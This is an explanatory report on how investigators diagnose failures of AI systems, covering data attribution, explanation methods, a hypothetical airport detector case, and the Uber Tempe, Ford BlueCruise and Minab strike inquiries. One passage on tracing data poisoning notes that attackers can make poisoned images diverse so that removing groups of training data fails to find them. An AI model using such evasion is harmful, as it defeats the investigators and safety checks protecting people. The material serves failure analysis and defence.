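The two parts need different responses. If there was more rain than in the test, the remedy is to improve the detector's performance in rain or to keep the tractor indoors when it rains. If the detector performs worse within the same kind of weather, something else has changed, such as clothing or the relation between vests and people. The accuracy of this division depends on the categories, because a change from drizzle to heavy rain within "rainy nights" will look like a worse detector. The division also describes the airport's overall error rate, so it cannot by itself explain a particular accident.

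### Which training examples were responsible?

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given answer. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but doing this for each of 50,000 images takes 50,000 retrainings. An influence function estimates the change from the trained model, without retraining.

Let g(z) be the gradient for a training example z, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the cost on z rises as that parameter increases. Let g(x) be the same list for the accident image x with the correct label, "worker". If engineers removed z and retrained, the cost on the accident image would change by about

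(1/n) × g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where n is the number of training examples. H is a table that describes how the gradient of the average training cost changes with the parameters, and multiplying by its inverse converts the loss of one example into a change in the parameters.

A large negative result means the example was harmful, because the detector would have done better on the accident image without it. In the simplest case, where H only rescales the result, the result is negative when the two gradients point in opposite directions. In that case, any training step that made the detector better at calling this poncho "cargo" also made it worse at recognising the worker.

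For a model with ten million parameters, H has 100 trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. The formula also assumes that training had settled at a minimum and that removing one example moves the parameters only slightly. Large networks do not reliably meet these conditions. Removing one image among 300 mislabelled ponchos also changes very little, because the model still learns the same mistake from the other 299. The ranking is best treated as a list of images to look at, since an image near the top may have a correct label, such as a photograph of baggage under a tarpaulin that resembles a poncho.

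Removing groups of examples addresses the problem of the 299 others, and is also a natural way to look for poisoned data. *UTrace* (2024), which investigates poisoning in models that several parties train together, cites an earlier paper by Shan and colleagues on tracing such attacks back to their data. Removing a random half of the training set may not be enough to find the poison. If an attacker planted 500 poisoned images, about 250 will remain, and if that is enough for the attack, it will work whichever half the engineers remove.

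Investigators can sort the training set into, say, 100 groups of similar images and remove whole groups at a time. If all the poisoned images are in one group, repeatedly halving the list of groups finds it in seven rounds. But if the attacker made the poisoned images look different from each other, they will be scattered across the groups, and removing any one group will leave some of them in the training set.

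### Explanations as debugging tools

Many programs are said to explain a model's answer by highlighting the parts of the image that mattered most. If the model misses a worker and the program highlights the cart next to him, an evaluator may think they have found the cause of the error.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020) tested explanation methods on models with known faults. The methods could reveal that a model relied on the background instead of the object, but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples. One family of methods gave the same picture even after random values replaced the parameters in a network's higher layers, so they could not have detected damage there. Participants in an experiment failed to recognise defective models from the explanations and relied mainly on the models' answers.

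*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) objects that the earlier, successful test with backgrounds assumed the examiner already knew the misleading clue. The paper found that explanations often work for a clue that somebody suspects but seem to struggle with an unexpected one. It also tested methods that rank training examples, so the objection applies to data attribution too.

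A later paper, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), gives a partial defence. It followed Adebayo's design by training a model with a known false clue, and found that some explanation methods exposed the clue better than others. The methods that did better in the paper's own tests of faithfulness also did better at this task, so an evaluator can improve the odds of finding a false clue by choosing a method carefully. But the researchers had again planted the clue themselves, so their result doesn't answer the objection about unexpected clues.

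For the tractor, an explanation that highlights parts of the image is useful after somebody has suggested a specific clue, such as yellow vests. Changing the image and running the detector again gives stronger evidence. If engineers recolour the vest from blue to yellow and the detector then finds the worker, they have shown that the colour affects the answer, whatever the highlighting looks like.

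### The worker in the poncho

In this invented example, a tractor hits a worker in a rain poncho who is standing beside a baggage cart on a wet evening. When engineers replay the incident, the detector misses the worker again, although the images reached it intact. In a simulation, the tractor brakes as soon as engineers insert the missing detection. The fault is therefore in the detector's output.

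The evaluator considers four explanations and assumes for now that exactly one is right. Based on the maker's history and working methods, she assigns a probability of 0.3 to mislabelling, 0.4 to overfitting, 0.1 to deception and 0.2 to distribution shift. Ratings from a failure analysis like that of Schmitt and colleagues can help with such estimates. That method multiplies ratings for a fault's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Only the last two matter here, because severity does not make a fault more likely.

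She then looks at the training images that most resemble the accident and finds that annotators labelled the workers in them "cargo". She thinks that she would have an 80% chance of finding this if mislabelling caused the miss, and a 10% chance otherwise, since every large dataset contains some bad labels. Bayes' rule multiplies each initial probability by the chance of the finding and divides by the total:

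| Cause | Before | Chance of finding "cargo" labels | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Overfitting | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Deception | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Distribution shift | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.31 | |

The probability of mislabelling rises from 0.3 to 0.77. The result depends on the starting probability, so a colleague who had started at 0.1 would now be at 0.47. The two agree that the finding multiplies the odds of mislabelling by eight, so they can agree on what to test next even if they disagree about the conclusion.

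Engineers cover a freight company's sticker on the cart and place a dummy in a poncho at the same spot. The detector still misses the dummy. If this result was 95% likely under the other explanations and 10% likely under deception, the probability of deception falls below 0.01 and the probability of mislabelling rises to about 0.80.

Retraining is a more direct test. The engineers train ten detectors on the original data, ten without the mislabelled images, and ten with the labels corrected. Only the random starting values differ within each group.

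| Training data | Detectors that miss the worker |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 10 |
| Mislabelled ponchos deleted | 6 of 10 |
| Labels corrected | 1 of 10 |

Correcting the labels clearly works, because if the labels made no difference, a fall from nine misses to one would occur by chance about once in 2,000 such experiments. It is less certain that the wrong labels did more harm than having no poncho images at all, because a fall from nine to six would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The maker can repair the detector without knowing this, but the answer matters for the next project because it determines whether leaving out doubtful images is a safe substitute for relabelling them.

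The engineers should also run the corrected detectors on the old test images, because an operator would have reason to switch off a detector that now brakes for every covered suitcase.

The evaluator still has to explain why the fault reached the apron. The test could not reveal it because the same annotators had labelled the test set. The escape point is the review before training, when a supervisor checked 500 labels, including ten on workers in ponchos, and approved them all. If those labels had included no ponchos, the evaluator would have to decide whether the supervisor should have chosen a better sample.

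The last question is whether an attentive operator would have stopped the tractor in time. The log shows that a form covered half the operator's screen and that she did not press the stop button before the impact. She had about 1.2 seconds in which pressing it would have helped. The airport repeats the scene with a dummy and 20 operators who have no other task. If only six stop in time, the worker would probably have been hit even with an attentive operator, and the airport needs a slower tractor more than stricter rules about paperwork. If 18 stop in time, the wrong labels and the operator's inattention were both causes, and the airport should find out who gave her the form. People who know they are being tested tend to be unusually alert, so the number for an ordinary shift may be lower.

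### Chance, combined faults and hindsight

Small differences between retrained detectors are much harder to detect than large ones. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which identical training runs differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points, even though the researchers had fixed the random numbers. Comparing one detector trained on the original labels with one trained on the corrected labels would therefore show very little. If correcting the labels lowered the chance of missing the worker from 60% to 30%, the engineers would need about 40 detectors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

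The table of probabilities has a different weakness, because it allows only one cause. Suppose the training data contains wrong labels and the detector also overfits. The engineers could try each repair alone and both together:

| Repair | Detectors that miss the worker |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Correct the labels | 8 of 10 |
| Stop training earlier | 8 of 10 |
| Both | 1 of 10 |

Anyone who tried the repairs one at a time would wrongly rule out both faults. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations doubles with each suspected fault. Five faults give 32 combinations, or 320 detectors at ten per combination. The evaluator can save work by first applying all the repairs at once. If the miss disappears, she removes them one by one to find which were needed. If it remains, the list of suspected faults is incomplete. The method of Wang, Zhou and colleagues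 assumes that any faulty component in a chain is enough to cause the failure, and it has no procedure for faults that do harm only together.

Hindsight affects which evidence the evaluator finds. She knew that the worker wore a poncho, so she looked for ponchos. If 3% of the labels are wrong, about the average that Northcutt's team found in well-known test sets, a collection of 50,000 images contains 1,500 wrong labels. Someone who searches long enough will find a few that resemble almost any accident. A long search therefore raises the chance of finding bad labels even when they were not the cause. If that chance were 0.5 instead of 0.1 in the calculation, finding bad labels would raise the probability that mislabelling was the cause only from 0.3 to 0.41.

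The evaluator can guard against this by checking a comparison group. If 60% of workers in ponchos are mislabelled but only 3% of workers in ordinary jackets are, the labelling problem is specific to ponchos. If the rate is 3% in both groups, she has found only the usual rate of mistakes. The person who checks the labels should not know which images relate to the accident. The evaluator should also write down which result would make her give up her preferred explanation before the retraining starts, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit it.

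## Three kinds of investigated failure

In the hypothetical poncho case, the evaluator could retrain 30 detectors and restage the accident with 20 operators. Investigators of real accidents rarely have that much access. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, federal investigators had detailed recordings of the software and the operator. They had less complete data on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driving system. The Pentagon has not released its findings on the missile strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, so most public information about the causes comes from leaks.

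### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo SUV that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on unusually complete evidence. Uber supplied the driving software's data for the whole trip, along with video of the road and the operator. Police obtained records of what the operator's phone was streaming, and investigators visited the road at the same time of night as the collision.

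The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 107 metres away, and then kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
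| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object, although the sensors had been tracking her across the road. It also did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict her crossing only from her movement, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

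The wrong classifications were therefore only part of the problem. If the software had kept her earlier positions when it reclassified her, it could have worked out that she was moving towards the SUV's lane, whatever label it gave her. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the program that used the classifications. Uber changed that program after the crash.

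The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard. The company was worried about false alarms and wanted time for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. The software did not alert the operator during that second. When it ended, a collision was unavoidable within the software's braking limits. The software then sounded an alarm and began to slow the SUV gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

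Removing only the one-second wait would have made the software sound the alarm and start slowing gently a second earlier. It still would not have braked hard, because the collision was already unavoidable within its braking limits when the wait began. Uber would also have had to let it brake hard to soften an impact it could not prevent. Even then, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the SUV would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the software could increase its braking only gradually. Uber later made both changes and let the braking build up four times as fast, which together would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 25 mph.

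The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 towards a dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

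### What the operator could have done

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. Her account did not match the tablet's log, and streaming records showed that her phone had been playing a television show throughout the trip. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

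Investigators found that people could see much further at the site than the dashboard video suggested, which weakens another possible explanation, darkness. The woman becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, but in a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The test conditions made the colleague easier to spot, because the officer knew what to look for and had plenty of time.

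The NTSB estimated the time available without using that distance. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and an attentive driver would then have been looking along the straight road towards the woman. Braking to a stop would have taken 2.1 seconds, leaving the driver a little under two seconds to notice her and react. A driver who spotted her as early as the software did would have had about 3.5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

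The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors: Uber assessed risk poorly, supervised its operators weakly and failed to counter their complacency; the pedestrian crossed while impaired by drugs; and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently. Several of these pass the but-for test, as do some of the software's design faults. Putting the operator first fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, although most of the NTSB's findings about the crash concern Uber.

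The video proves that the operator was distracted, but not that she relied too much on the software, because she might also have watched television while driving an ordinary car. The best evidence of overreliance is that on an earlier lap of the same road she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Hardly anyone could do that while steering by hand, so she must have been relying on the software to drive.

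### Uber's organisation

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae reanalysed public investigation reports on the crash to find out how an organisation can create such risks. He grouped the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (about what people know) and cultural. Because he used existing reports, the study adds no new evidence, and a framework built from one crash may not fit others equally well.

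The NTSB report describes many organisational failures. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. Five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, partly to put more vehicles on the road. Supervisors had cameras that could have shown them an operator using her phone, but they seldom watched the recordings. They knew of the risk because they had caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

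Uber also knew that pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks, and it used moving dummies to train its operators for this, but its software did not allow for it. Test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, but that did not compensate for a known gap in the design.

The NTSB did not establish why the classifier kept reclassifying her. At one point it attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk, but it also says that the software could recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks. The missing crosswalk therefore better explains why the software did not predict her path than why its labels kept changing. The training set might have had too few people pushing bicycles at night, or mislabelled them, or the classifier might have overfitted. Deciding between these explanations would require the training data and repeat runs.

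Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The newer version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several parts of the software by then, so the result shows that the combined changes would have prevented the crash, but not which of them were necessary.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise steers, accelerates and brakes on highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Ford calls it a convenience feature that meets industry standards for partial automation, according to Reuters' *Safety Board to Hold Hearing on 2 Fatal Ford Crashes* (2026).

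The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Ford's speed | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone |
| Stationary vehicles | One, in the centre lane | Two, in the left lane |
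| Deaths | One | Two |
| Ford driver | Distracted by the car's infotainment screen | Impaired, and probably using a phone |

Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before the impact. In each case, another driver just ahead of the Ford had avoided the stationary vehicle. This suggests that an attentive driver could have done the same, although the driver who swerved in Philadelphia lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

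The NTSB found that the driver in San Antonio had relied too much on the automation. BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and sounds an alert if the driver looks away from the road for too long, but a brief glance back reset the timer. If the alert came after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked at a screen for four seconds and then at the road for half a second would never hear it, despite watching the road only 11% of the time.

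In Philadelphia, the camera had a different weakness. It could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB concluded that the driver could have used her phone this way without triggering an alert.

The NTSB judged that both situations were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' emergency braking. It was dark, the cars were travelling fast, and the vehicles ahead were not moving. If the car in Philadelphia had been travelling at the legal speed, the system would have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or make the crash less severe. At 72.4 mph, a car needs about 2.6 times the braking distance it needs at 45 mph.

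Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a timer that resets after a short glance may be working as Ford designed it, but the design can still be at fault. The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking and for not requiring the car's speed-limit assistance to be on while BlueCruise was in use.

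The stationary Honda in San Antonio was also unusually dangerous. Its driver was impaired by alcohol, which the NTSB thought might have contributed to the crash. A witness who avoided the car said its tail lights and hazard lights were off, according to WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026). An NTSB photograph taken afterwards shows one hazard light on, but that light might have come on only in the crash.

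The causes are harder to separate in the Philadelphia crash, where the NTSB named impairment, disengagement from driving and speeding, and said that they might have interacted. Skores reports that cannabis may have worsened the effects of alcohol. A drunk driver might have failed to notice the stationary cars even without automation, but BlueCruise may have made it easier for her to keep travelling while paying little attention. Unlike the poncho case, the crash could not be restaged with one factor removed.

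Investigators also had poorer records than in Tempe. US law does not require carmakers to record how partial automation behaved in a crash. The data that Ford's cars transmit do not include direct signs of a crash, such as whether the airbags opened, so the company can be slow to learn of one. One dataset from the San Antonio crash ends about five and a half minutes before the impact, though investigators recovered information about the driver's gaze in the last five seconds. The NTSB found that carmakers differ in how many such crashes they report and where they get their information, so comparing BlueCruise's crash rate with those of other systems would be unreliable.

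### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab while children were in class. President Trump initially blamed Iran. In March, an American official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). The military then opened a formal investigation.

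Sources differ on how many people died. In March, Bowman and colleagues reported at least 165 deaths. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported at least 175, and Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180.

The most detailed count comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who announced in April that 156 people had died: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). Drop Site News, which interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, also counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). Bloomberg counted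 more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

The Pentagon has not published its report. In mid-October 2026, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

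### How the wrong record survived

In September, Bloomberg published an account of the unreleased inquiry, citing officials familiar with it. Several outlets repeated this account, but their agreement adds no independent evidence.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Satellite images showed a wall separating the two sites by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A playground and sports markings also became visible. Yet the American targeting database still listed the building as a military facility.

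An analyst noticed the change in 2019. According to press reports summarised by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the analyst recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database. The military therefore had the information, but the people choosing targets could not see it in the record they used.

The New Indian Express gives further details from Bloomberg's account. Officials had only days to review more than 1,000 potential targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders checked the Minab site and remained confident that it was military. The US Central Command team responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

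Several reviews provide much less protection if they all depend on the same record. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 97%. But if all five accepted the database entry without checking it, the extra reviewers would add almost nothing. To catch the error, someone had to compare the entry with recent images or another source.

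### Was artificial intelligence a cause?

The military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select and prioritise targets. Hindustan Times reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the quality of the intelligence or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the failure.

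Both could be true, because staff can rely on software for a check that its maker never promised. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people might have missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that the earlier version was defective or that a warning would have prevented the strike.

Others blame people rather than AI. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have been caused by new technology and was probably a common human mistake in wartime. The Intercept (2026) quotes Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, who called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards. Military Times cites former officials who blamed outdated data that people had fed into Maven.

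These explanations overlap more than they appear to in the argument. People maintained the database and approved the target, but if they skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, their reliance on the system was one of the human failures.

CNN's sources gave a different account in July, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the military's targeting platform did warn staff to verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". Overreliance is a poor explanation if staff saw warnings about this site and dismissed them, because they overruled the software, but it is plausible if no warning appeared and staff took that as reassurance. Both might have happened, in different teams. A log of the alerts and who saw them could settle much of the dispute, but none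 is public.

The role of Anthropic's language model Claude is also unclear. Military Times writes that Maven used it to rank targets, while The New York Times reports that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to lists of targets selected before the war. No public evidence establishes whether a model had any part in putting the school on such a list.

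The wrong database entry was operating data rather than training data, as Santoro also points out. A model that ranked the school highly because the entry described a military base might have responded correctly to a false input, and retraining the model would not have corrected the entry. In Nagy and Miller's list, this fault belongs under wrong operating data, which is not one of the five causes.

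Santoro argues that a person using the same database would have reached the same conclusion. This argument fits the evidence better here than it did for the Epic sepsis model. But it applies only to someone who relied on the database alone, since the 2019 analyst had already noticed the change.

Maven was also roughly 60% accurate at recognising objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report that Military Times cites. Those figures raise concerns about Maven in general but explain little about Minab, because no public account suggests that Maven mistook an image of the school for a military building.

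Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in the attack. The finding concerns legal responsibility and does not establish why the record was wrong or what staff expected of Maven.

### Which of the five causes the inquiries could establish

The evidence supports the five causes to very different degrees.

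| Cause | Tempe | BlueCruise | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | Not established | Not established | No evidence; the known error was in operating data |
| Validation error | Established in the broad sense: Uber had not adequately assessed known risks | Gaps in driver monitoring, but no clear finding about Ford's tests | Reported failures to check the target record; nothing known about tests of Maven |
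| Overfitting | Not established | Not established | No evidence |
| Overreliance | Established | Established in San Antonio, likely in Philadelphia | Reported by unnamed officials, but disputed |
| Adversarial deception | No sign | No sign | No sign; the school operated openly |

Overreliance appears in all three columns partly because it leaves evidence that investigators can easily use. A camera can record where a driver looks, and officials can describe what they expected from software. To find wrong labels or overfitting, someone has to examine the training data or compare several trained models.

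The NTSB could also make useful recommendations without doing either. In Tempe, it was enough to know that an attentive operator or the Volvo's own braking system would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. An agency concerned with testing on public roads could reasonably stop there, but a maker that wanted to repair the classifier would have to investigate further.

Three cases are too few to show which cause is most common. In each, people were supposed to catch the system's mistakes, so overreliance was possible. If a fully automatic system had an accident, there would be no operator to become distracted, so investigators would have to look for other causes.

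Some of the clearest faults also fall outside the five causes. An ordinary design decision made Uber's software discard the pedestrian's earlier positions, and the Minab record was wrong before any model processed it. An evaluator who considered only the five causes might have recorded overreliance in both cases and left those faults uncorrected.
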